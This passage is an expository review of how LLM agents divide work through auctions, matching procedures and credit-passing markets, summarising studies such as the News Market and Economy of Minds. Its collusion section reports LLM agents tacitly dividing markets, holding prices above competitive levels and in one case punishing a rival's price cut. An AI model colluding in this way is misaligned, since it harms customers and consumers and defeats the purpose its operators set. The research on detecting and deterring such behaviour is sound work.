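Trivedi and colleagues then simulated auctions with EmbedLLM, a dataset of scored answers to more than 30,000 prompts in mathematics, coding, reasoning and question answering. They used 110 models and sorted the prompts into 20 types. Each bidder had access to a prompt's type and its own value for the prompt, but only to the distribution of its rivals' values for that type. Bidders repeatedly adjusted their shading in response to one another until their bids settled. In an "adversarial" version, each bidder chose the response that most reduced welfare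 among those that earned it at least 95% of its maximum profit.

| How prompts reach models | Share of best welfare | Share on the method's worst prompt type |
|---|---|---|
| First-price auction, typical equilibrium | 99.2% | 96.0% |
| First-price auction, adversarial equilibrium | 98.8% | 93.0% |
| Best model for each prompt type | 89.4% | 64.0% |
| Best single model | 78.1% | 6.0% |
| Random choice | 54.2% | 8.3% |

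Actual losses were far smaller than the worst case allowed by the competitive-floor theorem, which guarantees only 79.9% for this market. The auction does better than routing by prompt type because a specialist can outbid the usual leader on the prompts where that leader is weak.

Losses were larger in a small market with one dominant model. When Trivedi and colleagues put the generalist Yi-34B-Chat up against three weaker niche models, the runner-up's value was on average 35.6% below the winner's. The winner bid 29.1% below its value, and the adversarial equilibrium lost 5.1% of the best possible welfare. The loss was 0.8% with two generalists and two niche models, and 0.4% with four similar generalists. Adding a second strong competitor thus removes most of the loss, and a platform can do this by entering its own model that always bids its true value. The platform can also exclude weak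 models before the auction, which slightly improved the worst outcomes in the simulations. But allowing only the model with the best average for each prompt type to bid lowered welfare to about 91%.

The simulation's most important assumption is that bidders have good estimates of their own value. For each prompt, Trivedi and colleagues estimated a model's chance of answering correctly from its results on the 16 most similar prompts, then subtracted a cost proportional to the model's size. They treated the result as the model's true value in both the bidding and the welfare calculation. The auction's lead over routing by type therefore comes from information that the bidders have and the router doesn't. A router with the same estimates could pick the best model every time. An agent that overrated itself would win tasks and then fail them, and the simulation doesn't include this loss.

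The reward must also measure quality accurately, and the agents must reach an equilibrium. Bidders in the simulation start from honest bids and mostly lower them, so the simulation may miss equilibria with greater losses. Agents that are still learning to bid could do considerably worse or better. The models, including Yi-34B-Chat and Qwen-1.5, are now old, but the theorems depend only on how the models' values compare.

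### When the lowest bid wins

These guarantees apply when agents pay for tasks. In most procurement the customer pays and the lowest bid wins, and a first-price auction then has no useful guarantee. *At What Cost?* (Palazzotto and Cristi, 2026) shows this with equilibria in which every agent asks for an enormous sum. Suppose one agent can do a task for 1 and another for 100, but both draw their bids at random from a range that starts at a million. A difference of 99 hardly matters at such prices, so their bids follow almost the same distribution and each wins about half the time. The average cost of doing the task is then about 50 instead of 1. Neither agent gains by undercutting, since a bid just below a million would win for certain but earn no more on average than the higher bids. With many more agents whose cost is 100, the average cost approaches 100.

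Such an equilibrium requires a customer who will pay any price. If the customer refuses bids above 100, which is also the highest possible cost, one can subtract every cost and bid from 100 and get an auction in which the highest bid wins. The 86.5% guarantee for independent values then applies to the savings below 100. With costs between 1 and 100, the average cost is at most

1 + (1/e²) × (100/1 − 1) ≈ 14.4

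times the lowest possible. A lower price limit improves this further, even though the customer must sometimes reject every bid and buy the work elsewhere for 100. The best fixed limit in this case is about 24, and it keeps the average cost within about 4.1 times the minimum. Palazzotto and Cristi also considered secret and random limits. They proved, under a mild condition, that a customer who knows only the range of costs can't improve on the fixed limit by more than a constant factor.

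### Bidding rings

So far, each agent has chosen its bid alone. A *bidding ring* is a group of bidders that agree not to compete with one another. In the second-price auction with costs of 4, 6 and 9, the agent with cost 6 could promise to bid 10. The agent with cost 4 would then win and receive 9 instead of 6, and the two could share the extra 3. The agent with cost 6 has no reason to break its promise, because it could win only by bidding below 4, and it would then be paid only 4 for work that costs it 6.

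In a first-price auction, the winner must bid just under 9 to get the same price. Its partner could then bid 8, take the job and earn 2, so the ring needs a way to reward or punish its members, which makes it harder to sustain. In both auctions, the agent with cost 4 still does the work if the members keep to their agreement, so welfare stays the same and only the customer loses. Welfare falls if the members take turns winning, or if the price is so high that the customer gives up on the job.

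### Dividing markets without an agreement

Language models can reach similar results without communicating. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (Lin, Ojha and colleagues, 2024), two copies of a model ran rival firms that each chose how much to produce of two goods. One firm could make the first good for 40 a unit and the second for 50, and the other firm's costs were reversed. Over 50 rounds, the agents saw past prices, quantities and profits but could not exchange messages. In a typical run with GPT-4.1, each firm withdrew from the market for the good that its rival made more cheaply and did not return. Consumers' gain from trade fell to about 73% of its level in the equilibrium without collusion.

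Part of this is an efficient division of labour, since each firm makes what it makes best. But GPT-4.1 also divided the market when the costs were 49 and 50, where specialising saved almost nothing. Under Lin and colleagues' demand formula, a complete division, with each firm producing a monopolist's quantity, lowers total welfare by about 3% when the costs are 40 and 50 and by about 14% when they are 49 and 50. Agents that bid for several kinds of task could divide them in the same way, by not bidding on each other's. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) cites research in which simple learning programs did this in auctions of several items.

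Fish and colleagues told language models to maximise long-run profit, without suggesting that they collude. Pairs of models quickly settled on prices above the competitive level. Later versions of the study found the same with GPT-5.2, and similar behaviour in first-price auctions. When the researchers inserted sentences about avoiding price wars into an agent's plans, it set higher prices, so this concern explains at least part of the result. In *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025), sellers colluded significantly more when they could talk to one another, and less under regulatory oversight.

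Telling agents not to collude has had mixed results. In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with two goods, using six pairings of models, three of which combined different models, and running each condition 90 times. Severe market division occurred in 50% of runs without any rule and in 44.4% with a written ban, a difference too small to be reliable. When a program monitored the market and imposed fines of 35% to 100% of a round's profit, the figure fell to 5.6%. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), however, reports that a plain instruction to avoid collusion did lower prices in a pricing game. The monitoring program looks mainly for specialisation and concentration, so its fines may also penalise agents for sticking to what they do best.

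High prices and divided markets don't prove that agents are colluding. A cartel lasts only if its members would punish one that cheats, and Tran and Yu (2026) tested for such punishment in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*. They copied a running market, forced one agent in the copy to cut its price, and compared its rival's behaviour in the two versions. Of nine language models that set prices without special training, only GPT-5.2 punished the cut, by matching it in full. Others had arrived at high prices through crude habits, such as fixing on particular numbers regardless of the currency unit. Threatening to fine such agents for retaliation would achieve little, because they aren't retaliating. Lin and colleagues saw that their agents never re-entered a market they had left, and concluded that the agents feared retaliation. Testing that would require forcing an agent back in and seeing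 how its rival responds.

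## What happens when agents pick or rank tasks and no money changes hands?

Agents can divide work without the prices that bargaining and auctions need. They either choose tasks or submit rankings to a program that matches agents with tasks. They still want something, such as credit or points, but they don't bid or pay one another.

Suppose two agents can each work on one of two tasks, the first worth 10 and the second worth 4. Agents that choose the same task split its reward equally, and each agent cares only about the reward it receives. If both choose the first task, each gets 5. An agent that switched to the second would get only 4, so neither switches. The group produces 10, although it would produce 14 if the agents chose different tasks. The second agent to join a task adds nothing to the total but takes half the reward from the agent already there.

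### Why selfish choices settle down

When agents pick tasks and what each agent gets from a task depends only on how many agents pick it, they are playing a *congestion game*. The usual example is drivers choosing roads. Robert Rosenthal proved in 1973 that every congestion game has an equilibrium in which no agent chooses at random.

The proof uses a *potential function*, a single number for the whole group that changes by exactly as much as the reward of whichever agent moves. When agents share rewards equally, a task worth v with k agents on it adds this to the potential:

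v + v/2 + v/3 + … + v/k

The kth agent to join a task adds v/k to the potential, which equals its share, and an agent that leaves subtracts its share. Every move that benefits the mover therefore raises the potential, so the moves must eventually stop, as deals that always raise welfare do, and they can stop only at an equilibrium.

In the example, the potential is 10 + 5 = 15 when both agents are on the first task and 10 + 4 = 14 when they are on different tasks. The agents therefore both end up on the first task, even though welfare is higher when they are on different tasks. A potential function shows that selfish agents will settle on an allocation, but that allocation may not be the one with the highest welfare.

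The argument also depends on agents moving one at a time. If two tasks are worth 10 each and both agents start on the first, each would gain by moving to the second. If both move at once, they end up on the same task again, and they could keep switching forever.

### Vetta's guarantee of one half

Vetta (2002), in *Nash Equilibria in Competitive Societies*, proved that welfare in every equilibrium is at least half the maximum if three conditions hold:

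- Extra work never lowers welfare, and it adds less (or at least no more) when others are already doing more. Mathematicians call such diminishing returns *submodularity*.
- Each agent receives at least its *marginal contribution*, which is welfare with the agent minus welfare without it.
- The rewards add up to no more than welfare.

Equal sharing meets these conditions in the example. Two agents on the first task each contribute nothing, because the other would do it anyway, and each receives 5.

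The guarantee holds because of what would happen if every agent did both its equilibrium task and its task from the best allocation. Welfare would be at least as high as in the best allocation. Because of diminishing returns, the extra work would add no more than the sum of what each agent would contribute if it alone switched to its task from the best allocation. An agent that switched would receive at least that contribution, and since no agent gains by switching, each already receives at least as much in equilibrium. These rewards total at most equilibrium welfare, so the extra work adds at most that amount, and the maximum is at most twice equilibrium welfare.

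Equal sharing can come close to this limit. Suppose ten agents choose among one task worth 10 and nine tasks worth slightly less than 1. All ten choose the large task and get 1 each, so welfare is 10 instead of almost 19.

Without diminishing returns, the guarantee can fail completely. Suppose a task worth 100 needs two agents, and each agent also has a small job worth 1. An agent that starts the large task alone achieves nothing, so both may stay with their small jobs and produce 2 instead of 100. *Strong Price of Anarchy and Coalitional Dynamics* (2013) shows that, for a class of games like this, equilibria in which no group of agents could gain by moving together achieve a fixed share of the best welfare. Agents would need some way to agree on a joint move.

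### Rewarding only what an agent adds

The outcome in the first example improves if each agent receives its marginal contribution. Two agents on the first task then get nothing, so one of them moves to the second task and gets 4. The other gets 10, and welfare is 14. When an agent switches tasks under this rule, its reward changes by the same amount as welfare, so welfare is the potential function. The VCG rule for auctions uses the same idea.

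The agents can still get stuck in a poor allocation. In an example from *The Robust Price of Anarchy of Altruistic Games* (2011), agent 1 can do either of two tasks and agent 2 can do only the first. Say each task is worth 1. If agent 1 does the first task, agent 2 can add nothing. Agent 1 would earn 1 on either task, so it has no reason to switch, and welfare is 1 instead of 2. Other reward rules have better worst cases. According to *Tractable mechanisms for computing near-optimal utility functions* (2021), Martin Gairing proved that when each task's value counts once however many agents choose it, the best achievable guarantee is 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the optimal welfare.

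To calculate an agent's marginal contribution, whoever sets the rewards must know what would have happened without that agent. If two agents write the same report, and one version is worth 10 and the other 7, the better writer contributes 3 and the other contributes nothing. Working this out requires valuing both versions.

When a task either succeeds or fails, a simple rule can reward each agent for what it adds on average. An agent receives the task's full value if it is the only one to succeed, and nothing otherwise. Suppose two agents each have an independent 50% chance of completing a task worth 10. Adding the second agent raises the chance of success from 50% to 75%, which is worth 2.5. That agent is the only one to succeed 25% of the time, so its average reward is also 2.5. Whoever gives the rewards must know the task's value and which agents succeeded, but not either agent's chance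 of success.

Raghavan (2024), in *Competition and Diversity in Generative AI*, studies this equal-sharing rule for people who use the same AI tool to produce content and can control only how likely each type of output is. With two producers and two types of content worth 3 and 2, the rule leads each producer to choose the more valuable type 80% of the time, for an average welfare of 3.6. If both must use the same probability, the best is 60%, which gives 3.8. Raghavan proves that rewarding only unique outputs leads producers to the best set of probabilities that they can all share, for any number of producers and any values.

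Even 3.8 is well below the 5 that the two would produce if they always chose different types. If one producer could see the other's choice first, equal sharing would be enough to make them choose different types, because 2 is better than half of 3. Without this information, identical agents have trouble avoiding the same choice. In Raghavan's tests with a word game, rewording a prompt hardly changed how a model ranked its possible answers, but different models could rank them very differently. Agents built on different models may therefore spread out over tasks more easily.

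Whoever sets the rewards can also deliberately misstate the value of tasks. If the reward for the first task in the original example is 7 instead of 10, sharing it brings only 3.5, and one agent moves to the second task. Alternatively, nearly all the credit for a shared task can go to whichever agent comes first in a fixed order, so that agents further down choose other tasks. Kleinberg and Oren prove in *Mechanisms for (Mis)allocating Scientific Credit* that either distortion can lead equally able researchers to the best division of projects. A fixed order is unfair, but it removes the need to work out what each agent contributed.

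### Deferred acceptance

Agents may also care which client they work for, and clients may care which agent they get. David Gale and Lloyd Shapley published a procedure for such cases in 1962, called *deferred acceptance*. Suppose three agents and three clients have these rankings:

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | X | Y | Z |
| Agent 2 | X | Z | Y |
| Agent 3 | Y | X | Z |
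| Client X | Agent 3 | Agent 2 | Agent 1 |
| Client Y | Agent 1 | Agent 3 | Agent 2 |
| Client Z | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 |

A program that has all the rankings works through them like this:

1. Agents 1 and 2 propose to X, and agent 3 proposes to Y. X provisionally keeps agent 2 and rejects agent 1. Y provisionally keeps agent 3.
2. Agent 1 proposes to Y, which prefers it to agent 3 and rejects agent 3.
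3. Agent 3 proposes to X, which prefers it to agent 2 and rejects agent 2.
4. Agent 2 proposes to Z, which is free. Everyone now has a partner, and the matches become final.

Agent 1 works for Y, agent 2 for Z and agent 3 for X. This matching is *stable*, meaning that nobody would rather be unmatched, and no agent and client would both prefer each other to their current partners. Agent 1 would rather work for X, for example, but X prefers agent 3. Deferred acceptance gives every proposer the best partner it could have in any stable matching.

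Under deferred acceptance, proposers do best by ranking clients honestly. An agent loses nothing by trying its favourite first, because a client that has provisionally accepted someone else will still switch to an agent it prefers. Under the *Boston mechanism*, once used to assign pupils to schools in that city, every acceptance is final. Agent 1 would then lose X to agent 2, find Y already taken by agent 3 and end up with Z, when it could have secured Y by falsely ranking it first. Clients can still sometimes gain by lying under deferred acceptance, and Alvin Roth proved that no procedure can always produce a stable matching while giving both sides a reason to be honest.

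A stable matching can be worse for the agents than an unstable one. Agents 1 and 3 would both be better off if they exchanged clients, and agent 2 would be no worse off. But X prefers agent 2 to agent 1, and agent 2 prefers X to Z, so the new matching would not be stable.

Rankings also leave out how much an agent prefers one task to another. Suppose the three agents from the first section each rank the jobs by their own cost, lowest first, and the agents are ranked for each job in the same way. Deferred acceptance then assigns the contract translation to A, the sales analysis to B and the program testing to C, for a total cost of 170. The cheapest assignment costs 150, but A would have to give up its favourite job, and without payments nobody can compensate it.

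### Do language models rank honestly?

*Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino, 2026) compared five matching procedures with free negotiation. Five agents proposed to five others in a market presented as one for jobs, high schools or nursery places. The study used five sets of preferences and two models, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and ran each combination 100 times. Every agent knew everyone's preferences, which makes it easier for an agent to find a lie that gets it a better match.

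Deferred acceptance produced a stable matching in at least 86% of runs in every setting. When agents negotiated with randomly assigned partners, the best setting reached only 60%. Agents that could choose whom to talk to did better and reached 99% or 100% in three settings, but most results were below 70%.

The table shows how often proposers reported their true rankings. Efficiency-adjusted deferred acceptance gives up some stability to allow exchanges like the one between agents 1 and 3. In a random-order procedure, agents take turns choosing from the remaining tasks.

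| Procedure | Is honesty always best? | Language models | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deferred acceptance | Yes | 95% | About 55% |
| Efficiency-adjusted deferred acceptance | No | 87% | About 70% |
| Random order | Yes | 99–100% | 40–60% |

For the two versions of deferred acceptance, Hoshino and colleagues reused instructions and preferences from an earlier experiment with people, so the comparison between models and people is fairly direct. The figures for random order come from experiments with different instructions. People were more honest under the efficiency-adjusted version, even though lying can help there. The models were more honest under mechanisms where honesty is always the best strategy, and they often lied successfully under the Boston mechanism.

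But incentives did not fully explain the models' honesty. Honesty is also always the best strategy in a procedure called top trading cycles, yet Gemini's honesty rate there was mostly between 70% and 90%. Under the efficiency-adjusted version, many lies left the agent with a worse partner. GPT-5.2 was also less honest when the market was for jobs than when it was for schools, although the rules were the same. The models sometimes named a procedure or its best strategy without having been told either, so part of their honesty may come from textbooks in their training data, which would not cover a new procedure.

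The agents also received their preferences in advance. An agent facing unfamiliar tasks would have to form a ranking before it could report one. *From Preference to Reciprocity* (2026) does not assume complete rankings and has language-model agents judge one another only when they meet.

### Sharing the workload evenly

Many organisations want everyone to do the same amount of work. Child welfare agencies in the United States, for example, often give each new foster care case to the caseworker who has waited longest, regardless of preferences. Highsmith (2026), in *Improving and Balancing Task Allocation with Market Design*, proposes a market with play money instead. Workers report how much they value each type of task, and a program uses these reports to spend each worker's budget on chances of receiving future tasks. The program cuts the budgets of workers who would get too much work and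 raises the budgets of those who would get too little, until expected workloads are equal and every task has a taker. It then assigns each new task at random according to the chances it has bought.

In the resulting allocation, no worker can gain unless another loses. Workloads are equal only on average. A typical caseworker with about 14 cases a quarter could expect to stay within about four cases of the average.

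Workers can gain by exaggerating how much they prefer some tasks to others, because the program gives a task to those who value it most relative to other tasks and can't balance this by giving them more work overall. Highsmith proves that no rule can remove the incentive to lie while also keeping long-run workloads equal and leaving no mutually beneficial exchanges. Any two of these three goals are compatible. For example, making one worker do everything leaves no such exchanges and no reason to lie, but workloads are unequal.

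In large markets, workers have little to gain by lying if all tasks count equally towards the workload. The chance that a worker can gain more than any fixed amount by lying approaches zero as the numbers of workers and task types grow, provided that task types don't multiply faster than workers and no type dominates. This is because honest workers in such a market already get almost only their favourite tasks. In simulations, Highsmith measured how far honest workers fell short of their best possible balanced allocation, which limits what they could gain by lying. The average shortfall fell from about 21% of the gap between their best and worst allocations with four workers to 5% with 60.

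With unequal weights, the same limit could exceed 50%, and it did not shrink as the market grew. A worker might misreport to get more of the low-weight tasks. The limit doesn't prove that such a profitable lie exists, but it no longer rules one out. This matters for software agents because their tasks can differ greatly in the computation they need.

Giving workers the tasks they prefer also doesn't guarantee better work. In most of Highsmith's simulations, the share of tasks done successfully was 10 to 20 percentage points higher than under rotation when workers tended to prefer tasks they did well. When they preferred tasks they did badly, the share was lower than under rotation by similar amounts.

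## How does payment reach agents that each do one step of a longer task?

Many jobs pass through several agents, and only the finished product has a value. Suppose a customer will pay 1.00 for a market report. One agent collects the sources, another analyses them and a third writes the report. Each step costs 0.10, so the report produces a gain of 0.70. But the customer has no use for the sources alone, so it isn't obvious how much of the 1.00 the collector should get.

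The VCG rule, which pays every agent for what it adds, is too expensive here. If no other agent can do their steps, the report fails without any one of the three, so each adds the whole surplus of 0.70. The rule would pay each agent its cost plus 0.70, a total of 2.40 for a report worth 1.00. Equal shares would be affordable, but the collector would then earn as much for bad sources as for good ones.

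Computer scientists call this problem *credit assignment*. Holland (1985), in *Properties of the Bucket Brigade Algorithm*, described it as deciding which early actions deserve credit for "setting the stage" for a later success. Holland's solution, the bucket brigade algorithm, is named after the lines of people who passed buckets of water to a fire.

### The bucket brigade

Each agent buys the unfinished task from the agent before it, does one step and sells the result to the next agent. The last agent collects the final reward. If several equally good agents compete at every step, they bid the price up to the most they can afford:

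| Step | Agent sells the result for | Cost of the step | Price it pays for the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write the report | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Analyse the sources | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| Collect the sources | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.70 |

The collector pays 0.70 to whoever put the job up for sale. If that is the customer, it receives this 0.70 first and pays 1.00 at the end, so it gets the report for a net 0.30, which is what the work cost.

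No agent needs to understand the whole chain. A collector, for example, only needs to know what analysts will pay. If it finds better sources that save any analyst 0.05, analysts will pay 0.05 more for them, so the collector earns more for better work even though the customer never sees the sources.

Holland's agents were simple rules inside one program. Each rule had a condition, an action and a number called its strength, which served as its money. When messages matched a rule's condition, the rule bid a fraction of its strength, and rules with more specific conditions bid a larger fraction. The highest bidders acted and paid their bids to the rules whose messages had triggered them. Holland compared a rule to a middleman, who survives only if his customers pay him at least as much as he pays his suppliers. The program doesn't have to store a long sequence of actions, because each payment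 involves only neighbours in the chain.

The drawback is that prices take time to adjust. After the first report, only the writer has learnt that a report brings 1.00. The writer then bids more for the next analysis, which raises the analyst's income and gives the analyst a reason to bid more for sources. A reward takes about *n* repetitions to reach an agent *n* steps before the end. Holland suggested shortening this delay with rules that stay active throughout a plan, such as "going home". Such a rule shares in the final reward, and the next time the plan runs, it pays the rule that started the plan.

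An agent might also try to sell work it hasn't done. Holland expected such "parasites" to lose money, because the next rule also checks the state of the world and often won't act if the necessary work is missing. Among language-model agents, this protection depends on how well the buyer can inspect the work. For example, an analyst agent that can't tell invented sources from real ones will pay the same for both.

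### When only one agent can buy

Now suppose that only one agent can write the report. It has no rival, so it can buy the analysis for 0.01. The analyst has already spent 0.10 on the work, so it loses 0.09 on every job even if it gets the sources for free. Eventually the analysts run out of money, and the collectors go bankrupt too because nobody is left to buy their sources. The writer then has nothing to write up, and the entire gain of 0.70 is lost.

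A writer that looked ahead would pay at least 0.20, enough to cover the two earlier steps, and could keep as much as 0.70. But an agent that maximises its profit on each purchase separately has no reason to pay that much, since the analysis is already finished. The damage also depends on which step the lone buyer does. A lone collector would pay the customer almost nothing for the job, but the report would still get written, because no agent before the collector has costs to recover.

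Even imperfect competition can prevent the collapse. Suppose the best agent at each step has a cost of 0.10 and its closest rival has a cost of 0.14. The rival writer can pay at most 0.86 for the analysis, so the better writer gets it for just over 0.86 and keeps a profit of almost 0.04. The rival analyst can then pay at most 0.72 for the sources, and the rival collector at most 0.58 for the job. Every winner makes a profit, and the total gain is still 0.70.

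These profits add up in a longer chain. Eight such steps would cost 0.80, so a reward of 1.00 would leave a gain of 0.20. But the price falls by 0.14 with each step back from the end, so the agent doing the first step could sell its work for only 0.02. It would lose 0.08, so the job would never start.

### Second-price auctions and clones

Holland's scheme could create money from nothing, a flaw that Kwee, Hutter and Schmidhuber point out in *Market-Based Reinforcement Learning in Partially Observable Worlds*. Another flaw was that a rule's wealth determined its bid. According to *Market-based Architectures in RL and Beyond* (2025), Jürgen Schmidhuber let agents set their own bids and required payments to balance. But nobody had proved that agents pursuing their own profit in such a market would find the best way to do the whole task.

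Chang, Kaushik and colleagues (2020), in *Decentralized Reinforcement Learning*, proved a result of this kind for second-price auctions, in which the winner pays the second-highest bid. They define an agent's value for an unfinished task as the total reward still to come if that agent acts next and the best agents do all the later steps. If everyone bids this value, the highest bidder is always the right agent to act, so the auctions together carry out the best overall plan. An agent can know its value without working out the plan, because if the later agents bid honestly, the next winning bid already reflects everything that will follow. Bidding honestly is then the agent's best response, so honest bidding by everyone is an equilibrium.

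The payments don't balance. In the chain with costs of 0.10 and 0.14, an honest writer bids 0.90 but pays only 0.86. To give the analyst the right incentive, the platform must pay it 0.90 and cover the 0.04 difference. The writer could also bid 5.00 without paying more. The analyst would then receive 5.00, and analysts would bid far too much for sources. Chang and colleagues call this a market bubble.

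There are also bad equilibria. In one example, an agent that values a task at 1 bids 100, while an agent that values it at 2 bids 0. The agent that values the task less gets it for free, and its rival could win only by paying 100.

Chang and colleagues gave every agent an exact copy to deal with both problems. An agent and its copy bid the same in the honest equilibrium, so the highest and second-highest bids are equal and no subsidy is needed. The copies also put pressure on bids while the agents are learning. They don't remove every bad equilibrium, since an agent could still bid 100 while its copy and all other agents bid nothing.

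In one experiment, agents had to move along a row of six positions, with a single reward of 0.8 at the far end. Without copies of the agents, no version of the market found the best policy. When a seller received only what the buyer paid, agents without copies learned to bid close to zero, while the bids of agents with copies passed the final reward back along the row. When sellers received the highest bid instead, bubbles formed even with copies, and agents that moved the wrong way outbid those that moved the right way.

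An agent with an exact copy has to pay the full value of whatever it wins, so it earns nothing. This matters a great deal when the agents have different owners, but it was no problem for Chang and colleagues, whose agents were all parts of one learning program.

### A market of similar agents

Gemp, Trivedi and colleagues (2026), in *Decentralized LLM Workflows via Sequential Auctions*, a Google DeepMind study, argue that an owner has no reason to take risks in a market that offers no profit. Nor will it copy its own agent, since the copy would compete away its earnings, and it will try to stop anyone else from copying it. Gemp and colleagues therefore tested agents that could do the same work but differed in cost or method. They compared three payment rules:

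| Rule | The buyer pays | The previous agent receives | With a lone buyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second-price | Second-highest bid | Highest bid | The platform pays the previous agent |
| Credit-conserving | Second-highest bid | Second-highest bid | The previous agent gets nothing |
| First-price | Its own bid | The same amount | The buyer learns to bid almost nothing |

The first simulation modeled translation without using actual text. Each agent could translate from one language into one other, and a finished job earned $1. Translating directly from French to English cost $0.50, but going through Spanish cost $0.02. With one agent for each pair of languages, the second-price market survived on subsidies, which reached $0.88 for a single step from Spanish. The other two markets collapsed. Agents that translated into Spanish could not recover their costs and went bankrupt. This left some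 agents earlier in the chain without rivals, so they cut their bids as well, and the failure spread back through the network.

Two agents for each language pair, with costs up to 50% above or below a base figure, were enough to restore the market. The market then found the cheapest route from French to Korean, through Spanish and English, for $0.04 and without a subsidy. But under the first-price rule, only two of the four bidding algorithms succeeded with two agents per pair, while all four succeeded with four agents per pair. Thompson sampling, one of the two that failed with fewer agents, estimates the lowest bid that would win, then bids at random around it. Even when the estimate is perfect, it loses half its auctions to less efficient rivals, and these losses can break the chain.

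Gemp and colleagues used the first-price rule in the rest of their experiments, because the second-price rule could require unlimited subsidies and the credit-conserving rule passed too little money back.

### The News Market

To test the first-price market on real work, Gemp and colleagues created 4,000 documents about 1,000 fictional controversies, so that no model could answer from memory. Four kinds of publisher held different documents: an encyclopedia, medical journals, news media and social media. Two agents competed to search each collection, one with narrow queries and the other with broad ones. Sales agents wrote the final answers. A task could pass from one publisher's agent to another's until a sales agent bought the collected evidence, answered the question and received the reward.

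All the agents used Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, a cheap model. The model did the searching and writing, and a small neural network attached to each agent learned what to bid. The table compares the market with a single controller that could search every collection.

| System | Success rate | Cost per task, in cents |
|---|---|---|
| Market with Mirror Descent bidding | 73.4% | 0.102 |
| Market with PPO bidding | 40.0% | 0.053 |
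| Controller on the same cheap model | 48.4% | 0.035 |
| Controller on Gemini 3.1 Pro | 78.8% | 1.060 |

The better version of the market came within about five percentage points of the stronger model's success rate at a tenth of the cost. It cost about three times as much as the controller running on the cheap model but succeeded far more often. The agents that participated actively also made a profit, which Chang and colleagues' copies could not do.

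The result depends heavily on how the agents bid. With Mirror Descent, an agent lowers its bid relative to its estimate of the task's value after a win and raises it after a loss. PPO, a standard algorithm for learning by trial and reward, compares each profit with the agent's recent average. As rivals raised their bids, profits shrank, so even a successful higher bid looked worse than average. The PPO agents learned to bid too little, and their market did worse than a single controller on the same model. Owners in an open market would choose their own bidding algorithms, and Gemp and colleagues' results don't show that they would choose well.

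The market also isn't fully decentralised. Before each auction, a central *assessor*, a language model, reads everything collected so far and rates from 0 to 10 how useful each agent would be next. The bidding networks have little other information. The assessor's instructions are to give a sales agent 0 or 1 while facts are missing and to give high ratings to agents that can find them. Much of the order of work therefore depends on the assessor's judgement. Comparing the market with a controller that uses the same ratings and simply gives each step to the highest-rated agent would show how much the bidding adds.

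The assessor accounts for nearly half of the market's cost in the table. Its share was about 95% on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from two paragraphs. The market answered 85.0% of those questions correctly, compared with 84.8% for the controller on the same model, but cost about eight times as much.

An experiment with olympiad mathematics used the auction to decide when to stop. An agent that would submit the current answer bid against others that would check or correct it, and the work ended if the submitting agent won. This market solved 74.8% of the problems, compared with 72.6% for a controller prompted to decide whether to make another correction. Both averaged about one correction for every four problems. PPO chose the bids here, so it can work even though it failed in the News Market. In all these experiments, agents worked one after another, and each considered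 only its profit on the current step.

### From the Hayek machine to Economy of Minds

A market can also produce sensible bids without agents learning to bid, if it removes the agents whose bids are wrong. Eric Baum built the Hayek machine on this principle in the 1990s and named it after the economist Friedrich Hayek, who saw prices as a way to use knowledge scattered among many people. *Toward a Model of Intelligence as an Economy of Agents* (1999) describes the system, in which small programs bought and sold the right to act. Programs that made money could create modified copies of themselves.

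*Evolution of Cooperative Problem Solving in an Artificial Economy* (Baum and Durdanovic, 2000) reported that programs that began as random code learned to solve almost all problems with stacks of 200 blocks, while competing methods managed at most eight. But when Kwee and colleagues rebuilt a version of the system, it typically reached a stack of five and then stopped improving. They also tried starting with five hand-written agents that already worked together. Progress slowed once agents could have offspring, probably because newcomers always outbid the effective agents.

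*Economy of Minds* (Qi, Su and colleagues, 2026) applies Baum's approach to language models. Its agents share the same underlying model but have different prompts. Each agent has one prompt containing a *wake-up condition*, which determines whether it may bid at the current stage, and another with instructions for what to do if it wins. It also has a fixed bid and a balance of virtual money. The highest bidder among the agents that wake up pays the previous winner and then acts. The last agent to act receives the final reward.

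Every agent pays regular rent, so one that never does anything useful eventually goes bankrupt. The system deletes bankrupt agents and may replace them with corrected versions. It also makes slightly changed copies of the richest agents, which Qi and colleagues call mutation. In a run on scientific questions, one agent began with four general instructions about showing its work and checking its units. After five generations, its descendant had eight, including one to count the equations and unknowns before calculating.

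The first time a newcomer wakes up, it bids slightly more than any competitor it meets. This guarantees it one chance to act, and its bid never changes afterwards. Suppose buying the analysis and writing the report is worth 0.90 to the best writer, but the highest current bid is 0.60. A good newcomer enters at 0.61, makes a profit and survives. Later newcomers enter at 0.62, 0.63 and so on, until one bids more than 0.90 and goes bankrupt. Qi and colleagues prove that the highest surviving bid ends up close to the best agent's value, as long as the same situation keeps recurring with stable payoffs and good newcomers keep arriving. If conditions change, the bids could stop matching what the work is worth.

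### Best runs and averages

Qi and colleagues report that Economy of Minds raised the score of a group of agents on MATH, a set of competition problems, from 15.9% to 57.0%. The agents used Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024. Some planned, some carried out steps and others checked them, and each could write only a short passage at a time. A *complete agent*, which used the same model without these restrictions, scored 51.9%.

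But 57.0% was the best run. The mean in Qi and colleagues' table of variations on the system is 43.9%, eight points below the complete agent. Changing the rent or the rewards lowered the mean by only two to five points but the best run by at least ten, which suggests that the 57.0% run was unusually good. On average, the market restored most, but not all, of the performance the agents had lost to the restrictions.

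The market's average compared more favourably on some other tasks. On questions about company finances, it averaged 52.5% and its best run reached 65.0%, compared with 45.0% for a complete agent. The test had only 20 questions, so the average lead amounts to one and a half questions. On research-level science questions, the market averaged 8.5%, with a best run of 20.0%, while a rival system of self-improving agents averaged 1.8%, with a best run of 5.0%. Economy of Minds also found designs for running a neural network on a chip that scored about 9% better than a complete agent's on a combined measure of energy and delay.

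Without auctions, the mean finance score fell from 52.5% to 48.0%, a difference of less than one question. It fell to 33.5% without copies of successful agents and to 26.0% without the corrected replacements for failed ones. Most of the improvement therefore seems to have come from rewriting the agents' prompts. John (2026) reports in *Building an Economy of AI Minds* that Qi and his colleagues plan to compare the system with single models on equal computing budgets, so it is not yet clear how much of its advantage comes from extra computation.

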